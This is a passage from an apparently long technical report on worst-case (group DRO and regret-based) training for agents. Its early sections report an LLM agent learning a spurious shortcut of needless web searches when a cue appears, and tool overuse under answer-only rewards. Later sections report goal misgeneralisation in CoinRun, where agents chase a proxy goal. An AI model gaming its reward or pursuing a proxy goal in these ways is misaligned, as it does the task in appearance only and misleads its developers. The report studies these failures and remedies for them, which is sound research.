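| Increase in searches on GSM8K (points) | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The effect almost disappears at 70% and below. This looks like a threshold, but each column shows a single run, and the study tested only one cue in this way. Repeated runs might show a gradual decline or a threshold in a different place.

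Each training run lasted only 30 steps of 64 questions, fewer than two passes through the 1,000 questions. Increases of 20 or 40 points are unlikely to be noise, but differences of a few points could be. The study does not show whether longer training would strengthen the shortcut or eventually remove it, or whether larger models would behave the same way.

### Penalising needless calls

The remedy in *Spurious Tool Use* adds a penalty to the reward. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, acts as a judge. It sees the question, the tool and the input to the tool, and decides whether a competent model could have answered correctly without that tool. Each call that it finds unnecessary costs 0.5:

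$$r^{\text{total}} = r^{\text{task}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of unnecessary calls})$$

With the penalty, a correct answer with one unnecessary search is worth 0.5, and a correct answer with two is worth no more than a wrong answer with no search. The cue then raised searches on mathematical questions by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy stayed about the same as without cues or improved.

The reason the penalty worked is less clear. If these runs used the same training questions as the runs without the penalty, no mathematical question in training contained the cue, so the penalty never applied directly to the behaviour in the tests. The agent may have learned never to search on mathematical questions, or it may have learned to search less on all questions, which would be a drawback because factual questions often need a search. The published results for the penalty cover only mathematical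 tests, so they do not show which explanation is correct.

Zeng and colleagues studied a broader problem, the overuse of tools with or without a cue. When they rewarded only the final answer, the average number of tool calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8 during training of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. If a correct answer is worth $\mathcal{R}$ and each call costs $\lambda$, a call is worthwhile when

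$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{call}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no call}) > \frac{\lambda}{\mathcal{R}}$$

Without a penalty for tool calls, even a tiny increase in the chance of a correct answer justifies a call. Zeng and colleagues then deducted 0.05 per call from the reward for correct answers. On three mathematical benchmarks, this reduced the average number of calls from 5.1 to 1.7, and average accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. *Spurious Tool Use* has a much harsher penalty, but it does not apply to necessary calls. A call that the judge rejects would have to raise the chance of a correct answer by 50 percentage points to make up for the penalty.

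Some recent work still bases the reward only on whether the final answer is correct. *PRIOR* (2026), for example, does this when training models that can make up to eight calls to a zoom tool and a code tool.

### What group DRO could do here

*Spurious Tool Use* defines its problem in terms of worst-group risk but does not train with group DRO, so the method's effect on this task can only be inferred. When the correlation is perfect, group DRO would probably not help much, because the conflicting group has no examples to upweight. It could only shift weight between factual questions with the cue and mathematical questions without it, and would probably give more to the mathematical ones, where accuracy was lower. This might slow the agent in learning to search, and perhaps in learning the shortcut, but the mathematical questions provide no evidence that the cue is misleading.

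In an image-classification experiment, *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) removed both conflicting groups from the Waterbirds training set. Group DRO then had a worst-group accuracy of 47.1%, compared with 7.0% for ERM. This does not show that group DRO had learned to recognise the birds, because 47.1% is below the 50% expected from guessing, and its average accuracy was only 55.6%, compared with 60.5% for ERM. Each class had only one group left, so the group weights could only rebalance the classes.

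Lee and colleagues reached 82.4% with their own method, DivDis, which uses extra data. It trains two classifiers that both fit the training labels but make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled images from all four groups. It then chooses between them using 16 labelled images on which they disagree.

Another option is to supply the missing cases. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs of images that show the same bird on land and on water. The method trains the network to represent both images in the same way, and it reduces the influence of the ordinary loss while the network's predictions still differ between the two images in too many pairs. On another version of Waterbirds without conflicting images, using 124 pairs raised worst-group accuracy from 37.9% to 86.3%.

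Good pairs are harder to make when the cue is difficult to separate from other features. On CelebA, Surner and colleagues used an image generator to change the gender of the person in a portrait, but the generator changed other things too. Worst-group accuracy with these pairs was 74.7%, compared with 88.9% for group DRO.

Making a pair of prompts requires only adding or deleting a line of text, so a developer who knows the cue could easily add it to mathematical questions to fill the conflicting group. But if 30% of the questions with the cue are mathematical, ordinary GRPO training already seems to avoid the shortcut, so group DRO would help little. Group DRO would be most useful when conflicting questions make up perhaps 10% or 20% of those with the cue and the developer cannot add more.

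Even then, the loss must penalise the needless call. For example, if the loss is 1 minus the reward for the final answer, the GSM8K results for the web-index cue give losses of 0.170 with the cue and 0.156 without it. After 100 updates with a step size of 0.01, the group with the cue would have only about 1.4% more weight than the group without it, although the agent searches about 45 times as often when the cue is present. If each question with a search also incurred one penalty of 0.5, the losses would be about 0.37 and 0.16, and the difference in weight would be about 23%. With the answer-tag cue, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the same test, so group DRO could give the group with that cue more weight based on the final answer alone.

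Group weights also cannot make up for a lack of variety in the agent's actions. *Spurious Tool Use* sampled eight answers for each prompt. If the agent searches once in every answer and all eight are correct, they all receive the same reward, even with the penalty. GRPO then gives each answer a score of zero, which a larger group weight cannot change. To learn anything from that question, the agent would have to answer it at least once without searching.

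## Worst-case training over tasks and environments

To apply group DRO to an agent, a developer replaces the loss on each group of examples with the return on each group of tasks or environments. If $J_g(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in group $g$, the worst-group objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{g} \; J_g(\pi) \;=\; \max_{\pi} \; \min_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g J_g(\pi)$$

High returns are good and high losses are bad, so the adversary now moves weight towards the groups with the lowest returns.

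This objective protects against a spurious cue only if the groups separate episodes where the cue helps from episodes where it misleads. For a car that has learned to expect heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night, the groups would have to combine time of day with traffic density. Most work on worst-case training for agents instead defines groups by task, robot or physical conditions.

### From losses to returns

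When a single agent learns many tasks, training usually gives each task the same number of episodes, so easy tasks get more experience than they need and hard ones too little. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) introduces DRATS, which collects more episodes from the tasks the agent is furthest from solving.

DRATS cannot identify the worst-performing task by lowest return alone, because reward scales differ between tasks. For example, the best possible return might be 1,000 on task A and 10 on task B, while a random policy gets zero on both.

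| Measure | Task A | Task B | Task that looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current return | 900 | 5 | B |
| Shortfall from the best return | 100 | 5 | A |
| Shortfall as a share of the possible gain | 10% | 50% | B |

The first measure would still pick task B after the agent had solved it, since 10 is less than 900. The second favours task A because its rewards are larger. DRATS uses the third, the normalised *return gap*:

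$$g_i = \frac{J_i^{\text{ref}} - J_i}{J_i^{\text{ref}} - J_i^{\text{rand}}}$$

Here $J_i^{\text{rand}}$ is the return of a random policy and $J_i^{\text{ref}}$ is a target return. If the target is the best achievable return, the gap is the agent's regret on a common scale.

The best achievable return is rarely known in advance, so DRATS normally uses the highest return observed so far. If the agent is stuck at a low return, the gap then looks small and the task wrongly seems solved. For tasks with a clear definition of success, Corrado and colleagues therefore start with the highest return that the reward rules allow and switch to the observed maximum once the agent succeeds in, for example, more than half of its attempts.

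Returns are also noisy. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time, a success rate measured over 25 episodes has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and one measured over 5 episodes has a standard error of 22. An adversary that put all its weight on one task would stop collecting episodes from the others and lose track of how well the agent does on them. DRATS limits this with a penalty on distance from equal weights, which gives the target weights

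$$q_i = \frac{\exp(\eta\, g_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\eta\, g_j)}$$

With $\eta = 5$, the gaps of 10% and 50% in the example give weights of about 12% and 88%. The algorithm moves towards these weights through small exponential updates and never lets a task's share fall below a set minimum. If the gaps stop changing, the weights settle at these values, whereas in the original group DRO algorithm a task that the agent cannot improve on would keep gaining weight.

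The largest difference from supervised learning is that the weights can determine which data the agent collects. Suppose an agent has 1,000 episodes to divide among ten tasks, and the hardest task has a weight of one half. If training samples the tasks equally and reweights their losses, it collects 100 episodes of the hardest task and multiplies their losses by five. If it samples by weight, as DRATS does, it collects 500. The expected update is the same, but the estimate for the hardest task has less than half the standard error. Group DRO cannot do this on Waterbirds, because a larger weight does not add to the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. However, more episodes help little if the agent keeps repeating the same unsuccessful actions.

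Corrado and colleagues tested DRATS on MetaWorld's MT10 and MT50, which contain 10 and 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, and on six standard control tasks. They report that the agent learned from less data and had a higher return on its worst task than with existing task-sampling methods. They also proved that the worst return gap approaches the best achievable value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. As with group DRO, the guarantee depends on low regret and may not hold for neural networks.

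The groups in DRATS are tasks, not combinations of a task and a spurious attribute. The policy also receives the task's identity as input, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' image and text models receive no group label at test time. A policy could therefore use a different shortcut in each task and still have a high return on all of them.

### Robust Markov decision processes

An older approach to worst-case reinforcement learning has no groups. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent's environment. It consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A *robust MDP* replaces this rule with an uncertainty set. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual form, in which the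 adversary may choose any rule within a distance $\sigma$ of the training environment's rule $P^0$. The value of an action under the best robust policy then satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \inf_{P \in \mathcal{U}^{\sigma}(P^0_{s,a})} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If total variation measures the distance and $\sigma = 0.1$, the adversary can move 10% of the probability from the best next state to the worst.

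The adversary makes this choice separately for every state and action, a property called *rectangularity*. Rectangularity lets an algorithm solve the problem one step at a time, but it also allows combinations of transition rules that don't occur in any real environment. For example, a robot might have to reach a goal in a building with two corridors and a staircase. The left corridor is blocked in one environment, and the right corridor is blocked in the other. Reaching the goal through a corridor gives a reward of 10, each blocked attempt reduces the return by 2, and taking the stairs gives a return of 6.

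| Policy | Left corridor blocked | Right corridor blocked | Adversary chooses at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try left, then right, then the stairs | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Take the stairs at once | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first policy has a worst-group return of 8, so it ranks above the stairs under the worst-group objective. In a robust MDP that covers both environments, the adversary can use the first environment's rule when the robot tries the left corridor and the second environment's rule when it tries the right. Both corridors are then blocked, so the robust policy takes the stairs. Under the worst-group objective, the adversary must keep the same environment for the whole episode, so if the agent finds one corridor blocked, it can infer that the other is open.

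A robust MDP is more suitable for small, unpredictable errors, such as slightly wrong friction in a simulator. It does not necessarily need more data either. Chi and colleagues studied problems with finitely many states and access to a simulator. They found that if distance is measured by total variation, learning a robust policy takes no more samples than learning an ordinary one, up to constant and logarithmic factors, and takes fewer when $\sigma$ is large. With the $\chi^2$ divergence, it can take many more.

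As in supervised learning, the size of the uncertainty set is hard to choose, and a large set can also make training unstable. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, increase the size during training. Their algorithm estimates how much return the agent would lose if the set grew slightly, and expands the set more slowly when that loss is high. Average return under perturbations was 24.1% higher than with non-robust training and with fixed or hand-designed schedules. The perturbations shown for one test environment, a hopping robot, changed its actions, observations and physical conditions, but were not designed to reverse a correlation the agent had learned.

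### Uncertainty about the group

In both the corridor example and DRATS, the environment stays the same throughout an episode, but the robot has to work out which environment it is in. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied agents in this position in *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables*. In their model, the *group distributionally robust MDP*, each episode begins with a random draw of a group $z$, then of a task $m$ from that group. The agent sees neither. It keeps a *belief* $b(z)$, a probability for each group, and updates it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives.

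The belief may be wrong, so training prepares the policy for errors in it:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\hat b \,:\, d(\hat b,\, b) \le \xi} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \hat b}\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mu_z}\big[J_m(\pi)\big]$$

Here $\mu_z$ gives the probability of each task in group $z$, and $d$ is the total variation distance. The *ambiguity set* is the set of beliefs within $\xi$ of the agent's own. The formula shows the problem for a single belief. In the full model, the belief changes during the episode and the adversary chooses a new perturbation at each step.

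Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a choice between two actions. The risky action gives a reward of 22 in task 0 and 0 in task 1, while the safe action always gives 5. Group 0 contains task 0 with probability 0.8 and task 1 with probability 0.2, and group 1 contains only task 1. The agent assigns equal probability to the two groups, and $\xi = 0.2$.

| What the adversary can choose | Worst-case value of the risky action | Best choice |
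|---|---|---|
| Belief about the group, within 0.2 | 5.28 | Risky |
| Belief about the task, within 0.2 | 4.40 | Safe |
| Any group | 0 | Safe |
| Any task | 0 | Safe |

In the first row, the adversary can lower the probability of group 0 from 0.5 to 0.3, which gives $0.3 \times 0.8 \times 22 = 5.28$. In the second, it can lower the probability of task 0 from 0.4 to 0.2, which gives $0.2 \times 22 = 4.40$. Changing the belief about groups lowers the value less because the adversary cannot alter the mix of tasks inside a group.

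Xu and colleagues proved that, for the same $\xi$, the worst-case value is never lower when the adversary perturbs beliefs about groups instead of tasks. They present this as a way to avoid overly cautious policies. But the value is higher because the adversary is weaker, and the method can choose an action that does very badly in one group. In the example, the risky action gives no reward in group 1. Worst-group training (the third row) would choose the safe action.

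The researchers built the idea into three existing algorithms. Two of the resulting versions, GDR-DQN and GDR-SAC, use a network that estimates the value of an action given the current state and belief. The usual training target for this estimate is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next step. The robust versions compute the next step's value under the worst belief in the ambiguity set, which they find by repeatedly making small changes to the belief.

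The third, GDR-PPO, adjusts the policy more directly. It lowers the advantage of an action by the amount of value that the agent could lose through an error in its belief:

$$R_{\text{drop}} = V(b_t, s_t) - \min_{\hat b \,:\, d(\hat b,\, b_t) \le \xi} V(\hat b, s_t)$$

If the estimated value is 10 under the current belief and 7 under the worst nearby belief, the advantage falls by 3. Training therefore reinforces actions less in situations where a wrong belief would lower the estimated value.

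Xu and colleagues tested each algorithm in a different environment:

| Environment | Algorithm | What defines the groups | What varies within a group | Groups | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander (Box2D) | GDR-DQN | Normal or swapped left and right engines | Engine power | 2 | 4 |
| HalfCheetah (MuJoCo) | GDR-SAC | Which of six joints has failed | Body mass | 6 | 18 |
| Google football, three attackers against two defenders | GDR-PPO | Types of players on each side | Skill levels | 2 | 4 |

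Over five runs in each environment, the group-based method reached a higher average return than a version that perturbed beliefs about individual tasks. The task-based version was unstable in LunarLander and HalfCheetah. A third method, which perturbed the observed state instead of the belief, failed to learn in any of the three environments.

The researchers then made the agents' beliefs less accurate at test time. The group-based method was more robust than the alternatives in HalfCheetah and football, but the LunarLander results varied a lot between runs. On HalfCheetah, increasing $\xi$ up to 0.2 improved robustness, but values of 0.25 and above easily made training unstable.

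In these experiments, the simulator supplied a noisy hint based on the true group at each step, which let the researchers control the size of the errors. The experiments therefore did not test whether an agent can identify its group from what it observes. The groups differed in physical dynamics or in how other players behaved, not in whether a cue was misleading. The method could apply to a hidden spurious correlation if the correlation differed between groups, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

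Corrado and colleagues describe DRATS as the first application of DRO to multi-task reinforcement learning in continuous control. Xu and colleagues had already used DRO on HalfCheetah, a continuous-control environment, although their adversary changes the agent's belief about the task rather than how often the agent trains on each task.

### Spurious correlations between parts of the state

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem closest to the one that group DRO addresses in image classification. Its main example is a car that has learned to expect heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Human activity affects traffic and usually follows the sun, but the agent does not observe it. Daylight itself does not cause traffic. A special event can fill the roads at night, and a policy that relies on the usual pattern may then fail.

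A hidden variable that influences several parts of the state is a *confounder*. Ding and colleagues add one, $c_t$, to the MDP. At each step, nature draws $c_t$ from a distribution $P^c$, and each component $i$ of the next state depends on it:

$$c_t \sim P^c_t, \qquad s_{t+1}^i \sim P_t^i(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, c_t)$$

The uncertainty set contains distributions of the confounder, not arbitrary transition rules. The robust policy maximises the lowest expected return over this set. Changing the confounder can greatly alter several parts of the state together while leaving the rest of the environment unchanged.

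In an example from their proof, the state consists of two bits that start at 0, and the agent earns 1 at every step where the bits match. After the first step, the first bit takes the value of the confounder and the second takes the value of the agent's action, and neither changes again. In training the confounder is always 0, so choosing 0 earns 100 over 100 steps. If the confounder becomes 1, the same choice earns only 1 in total.

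An ordinary robust MDP does not prevent this failure. Its adversary can make choosing 0 look worse, but it can also leave choosing 1 as bad as it was in training, so choosing 0 remains the best option for every $\sigma$ below 1. A change in the confounder, by contrast, makes one choice worse and the other better at the same time. If the confounder can take either value, the best worst-case policy is to choose at random, which earns an average of 50.5 in both cases. In this example, the problem is the same as worst-group training over two environments, one for each value of the confounder. Under the training conditions, the random policy earns just over half the return of always choosing 0.

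In practice, the agent observes neither the confounder nor its effects separately. Ding and colleagues' algorithm, RSC-SAC, approximates a change in the confounder by altering recorded states:

1. Take a recorded state and pick one of its components $i$ at random.
2. Search a batch of other states for one that differs strongly in component $i$ but little in the rest.
3. Copy that state's value of component $i$ into the original state.
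4. Use a learned model to predict the next state and reward for the altered state.
5. Train the policy on a mixture of original and altered data with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The second step selects the state $k$ that maximises

$$\frac{(s_t^i - s_k^i)^2}{\sum_{j \ne i} (s_t^j - s_k^j)^2}$$

Suppose a daytime state has brightness 1.0 and traffic 0.9. A night-time state with brightness 0 and traffic 0.1 scores $1/0.64 \approx 1.6$, while a dusk state with brightness 0.2 and traffic 0.7 scores $0.64/0.04 = 16$. The algorithm copies the dusk state's brightness into the daytime state, which creates a case of heavy traffic in poor light.

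The prediction model learns which components of the state affect which outcomes, and a penalty encourages it to drop unnecessary connections. Otherwise, the model could reproduce the spurious correlation in its predictions for the altered states.

Group DRO increases the weight of existing conflicting cases, while RSC-SAC creates new ones. RSC-SAC requires neither group labels nor knowledge of which component is spurious. However, a random swap can also break a real causal relationship, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this may reduce performance.

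They built eight tasks in Carla, a driving simulator, and Robosuite, a robot-arm simulator, then changed the correlation at test time. The table gives returns as a fraction of SAC's return without the change. The "noise-trained" agent learned from states with added Gaussian noise, as an approximation to a robust MDP. The best baseline is the highest score among SAC, the noise-trained agent and five other methods.

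| Task | Pattern in training | SAC | Noise-trained | Best baseline | RSC-SAC | RSC-SAC, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Traffic by day, none at night | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Behavior | Other car always speeds up | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians obey the traffic light | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| CarType | Trucks slow, motorcycles fast | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
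| Lift | Cube's colour matches its side of the table | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Stack | Cube and plate on the same side | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Wipe | Shape of the dirt indicates the cube's side | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Door | Handle low when the door is near | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

RSC-SAC had the highest return on every task, averaging 0.91 compared with 0.40 for SAC. It lost little when the correlation stayed the same. The noise-trained agent averaged only 0.31 after the change, so training for small disturbances did not prepare it for a different correlation.

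That agent did better on the kind of change it had trained for. On Lift with a small amount of random noise, an agent trained with the same amount scored 0.96, RSC-SAC scored 0.94 and SAC scored 0.77. With ten times as much noise, all three scored about 0.5 or less. Protection against spurious correlations is therefore separate from protection against random noise, and testing one is a poor way to assess the other.

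Ding and colleagues also checked whether the improvement came only from encouraging the agent to use fewer inputs. A penalty that encourages this helped SAC when the cue was irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of a cube. It did not help when both correlated features mattered, such as the positions of a cube and a plate. In that case the agent must use both features and handle new combinations of them, which the altered states supply. Altering anywhere from 20% to 70% of the data worked well. Above 80%, performance fell whether or not the correlation changed.

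The comparison did not include group DRO. Ding and colleagues note that such methods assume access to environments with different values of the confounder, which is not always realistic. The benchmark also suits their algorithm, because the algorithm works by swapping numbers in the state and each correlation involves quantities that appear there as separate numbers.

The states in these experiments contain 12 to 110 numbers, with separate values for quantities such as brightness or position. Changing one pixel in a camera image would not turn day into night, so the swap would need a representation that separates time of day from traffic. Ding and colleagues suggest that generative models could provide one, but tested the algorithm only on low-dimensional states.

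### Choosing data for robot imitation

In imitation learning, training minimises a loss over a fixed set of recorded demonstrations, so group DRO applies almost unchanged. *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024) used it to decide how much of each data source to include, with scenes within one robot dataset, or whole datasets from different robots, as the groups. Developers had previously set such proportions largely by judgement. For example, the RT-X robot models were trained on 12 datasets from a collection of more than 60, with weights chosen by experts.

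Re-Mix does not use the raw loss on each group, because some movements are harder to predict than others however good the policy is. It first trains a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on the original mixture, then solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g \big[ L_g(\pi_\theta) - L_g(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \big]$$

The difference in brackets is the *excess loss*. If the policy's loss is 2.0 on unscrewing a bottle cap and 0.8 on picking up an object, and the reference losses are 1.9 and 0.5, then the excess losses are 0.1 and 0.3. The adversary gives more weight to picking up objects because the policy has more room to improve there. Oren and colleagues used a similar correction for topics that are inherently hard to predict.

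Robot data required further changes because different robots move at different speeds and over different distances, so their losses are not directly comparable. Hejna and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two groups, one of real demonstrations and one with random actions that no policy could learn to predict. When they only rescaled the real actions to lie between −1 and 1, group DRO put 94.3% of the weight on the random data. When they instead gave the real actions the same mean and variance as the random ones, that share fell to 15.8%. They also divided continuous actions into bins, which limits the influence of extreme values on the loss.

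Overfitting is a problem here too, because some robot datasets contain only about 100 demonstrations. If the reference policy memorises a group, its loss there is close to zero, and the excess loss is no better than the ordinary loss. Hejna and colleagues therefore stopped training the reference policy before it overfitted any group.

Re-Mix keeps the group weights from group DRO but discards the policy, then trains a new one on the reweighted mixture in the ordinary way, partly because models trained directly for the worst case often do worse on average. In tests with two types of robot arm, the new policies outperformed those trained with equal weights by 38% on average and those trained with expert-chosen weights by 32%. The weights also made it possible to cut the data to a quarter of its original size with little loss in performance.

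A later paper, *ProMix* (2026), reports a smaller advantage over equal weights. Its method also uses excess loss, but needs about a tenth as much compute to search for the weights. Its average success rate was 76.2%, compared with 74.8% for a reimplementation of Re-Mix and 68.4% for equal weights. The confidence intervals of the two DRO methods overlap, so the main difference between them is compute. The gain over equal weights was larger in the worst group, where success rose from 51.4% to 68.5%.

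Both methods define groups by the source of the data, not by a spurious attribute. Suppose the pot is always to the left of the sink in one kitchen and always to the right in another. A policy that recognises the kitchen could reach for the usual place without looking for the pot, and still have a low loss in both groups. Reweighting the two kitchens would not expose this shortcut. The developer would need to collect demonstrations with the pot in an unusual place and put them in a separate group.

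## Worst-case regret in place of worst-case return

Worst-case training helps only if performance on the worst case can be improved. If one group has random labels or one task is impossible, the adversary keeps its weight on that group or task, and the model learns little from it.

### An unsolvable level

Researchers who train agents across many environments call one configuration, such as a particular maze, a *level*. Suppose that there are two levels. In level A, a wall cuts off the goal, so every policy scores 0. Level B is solvable, and scores there range from 0 to 1. The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ on level $k$ is the best achievable return on that level minus the return of $\pi$:

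$$\text{Regret}_k(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_k(\pi') - J_k(\pi)$$

| Policy | Return on A | Return on B | Worst-case return | Regret on A | Regret on B | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half-trained | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fully trained | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three policies have the same worst-case return, so maximising it gives no reason to prefer the trained one. Worst-case regret ranks them correctly, because no policy can get a return above 0 on level A.

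The difference also affects the weights during training. Suppose the agent's return on B stays at 0.5 for 1,000 exponential updates with a step size of 0.01. B then ends up with 0.7% of the weight if the adversary targets low returns, and 99.3% if it targets high regret.

This is a different quantity from the regret in group DRO's convergence proof, which concerns a player's choices over a whole training run.

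### Noisy groups in supervised learning

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) makes the same argument for supervised learning. In its example, a model must estimate the mean of two distributions under squared loss, and the only available estimates are 0.3 and 0.6. The first distribution always gives 0.1. The second gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5.

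| Estimate | Loss on first | Loss on second | Worst loss | Regret on first | Regret on second | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

DRO chooses the estimate 0.6. Compared with 0.3, this lowers the loss on the noisy distribution by 0.03 and raises it on the other by 0.21. But 0.25 of the loss on the noisy distribution is noise that no estimate can remove. If we first subtract each distribution's best achievable loss, the choice becomes 0.3.

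The algorithm that Agarwal and Zhang propose changes the group weights almost as group DRO does:

$$q_g \;\propto\; q_g^{\text{old}} \exp\big(\eta\,(L_g(\theta) - L_g^*)\big)$$

Here $L_g^*$ is the lowest loss that any available model achieves on group $g$, so the developer first has to fit a model to each group.

Minimising worst-case regret can also lead to a bad choice. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models, whose losses on two distributions are roughly (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.51, 0.4). Worst-case regret selects the second model, because its regret is at most 0.5, while the third has a regret of 0.51 on the first distribution. DRO selects the third, which has a far lower loss on the second distribution, and Agarwal and Zhang call this arguably the right choice. The problem is that regret on the first distribution is measured against the zero loss of the first model, which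 does terribly on the second.

Replacing loss with regret makes no difference on the usual group DRO benchmarks. Each group in Waterbirds or CelebA contains a single label, so a model that always predicts that label has no loss on the group. The best achievable loss is therefore zero for every group, and regret equals loss. Regret matters when groups are tasks, data sources or kinds of patient, some of which are harder than others.

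Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, applied worst-case regret to patients who had undergone different medical tests. A group with fewer tests may have a higher loss simply because its data contain less information. To estimate each group's best achievable loss, they trained several kinds of model on part of the group's data and measured the selected model's loss on the rest. They then lowered the estimate by a margin for sampling error, because too high an estimate would understate how much the group's loss could be reduced. An equal error in every group would not change which group looks worst.

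Their method reduced worst-group loss by up to 79% compared with existing methods. It also shared information between groups in a new way, so using regret does not account for all of that gain.

### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

Another line of work uses regret to address a problem much closer to spurious correlation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level.

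When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal that coincided with the intended one in training. The reward was correct throughout, so this differs from failures in which a developer rewards the wrong thing. It also differs from a loss of capability, in which the agent would get stuck or run into enemies.

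In this report's terms, the coin's position is the spurious attribute, and levels with the coin away from the end are the conflicting group, which was absent from training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

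An agent's behaviour alone is often consistent with several goals. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall at the end instead of simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agents went straight through it all 114 times they reached it. Yet the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on those values. The part that chose actions and the part that predicted reward had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

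Predicting which goal an agent will learn remains an open problem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies it with agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

### Letting an adversary choose the levels

A developer who suspects the coin's position can vary it. *Unsupervised environment design* looks for informative levels without being told which feature matters. The developer specifies what can vary, such as the positions of walls and goals, and an adversary chooses levels from that range. In the regret-based version, the agent and the adversary play the game

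$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{k} \; \text{Regret}_k(\pi)$$

Regret is low on levels the agent has mastered and on levels nobody can solve. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that regret is highest on levels that are challenging but solvable.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked whether such an adversary can prevent goal misgeneralisation. They call the unintended goal a *proxy goal*. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best return for the true goal. In the other levels, every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Distinguishing levels make up a small share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment.

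They proved two theorems about policies that are within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, since real training never reaches the exact optimum:

- **Average return.** If returns lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average training return pursues the proxy goal and loses more than $\beta C$ in deployment.
- **Worst-case regret.** Every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment.

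Suppose 1% of training levels and all deployment levels are distinguishing, with $C = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$. A policy that pursues the proxy goal loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance, but it may lose more than 0.5 in deployment. Under the regret objective, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, where this policy's regret is far above 0.02.

The proof of the second theorem is short. If the agent can see the whole level, one policy can be optimal on every level, so the lowest worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels.

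The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The adversary must be able to produce the levels that occur in deployment and find those with the highest regret, although if it falls short, the bound weakens only in proportion. The reward must also be correct on distinguishing levels, where developers have had little chance to check it. The theorems use the same tolerance for both objectives, but coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every level is much harder than doing so on average. The result for average return shows only that a bad policy can meet that objective within the tolerance, not that training will find such a policy.

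### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested the idea in three small mazes, with a mouse as the agent. In ordinary levels, the two goals require much the same behaviour.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with random levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
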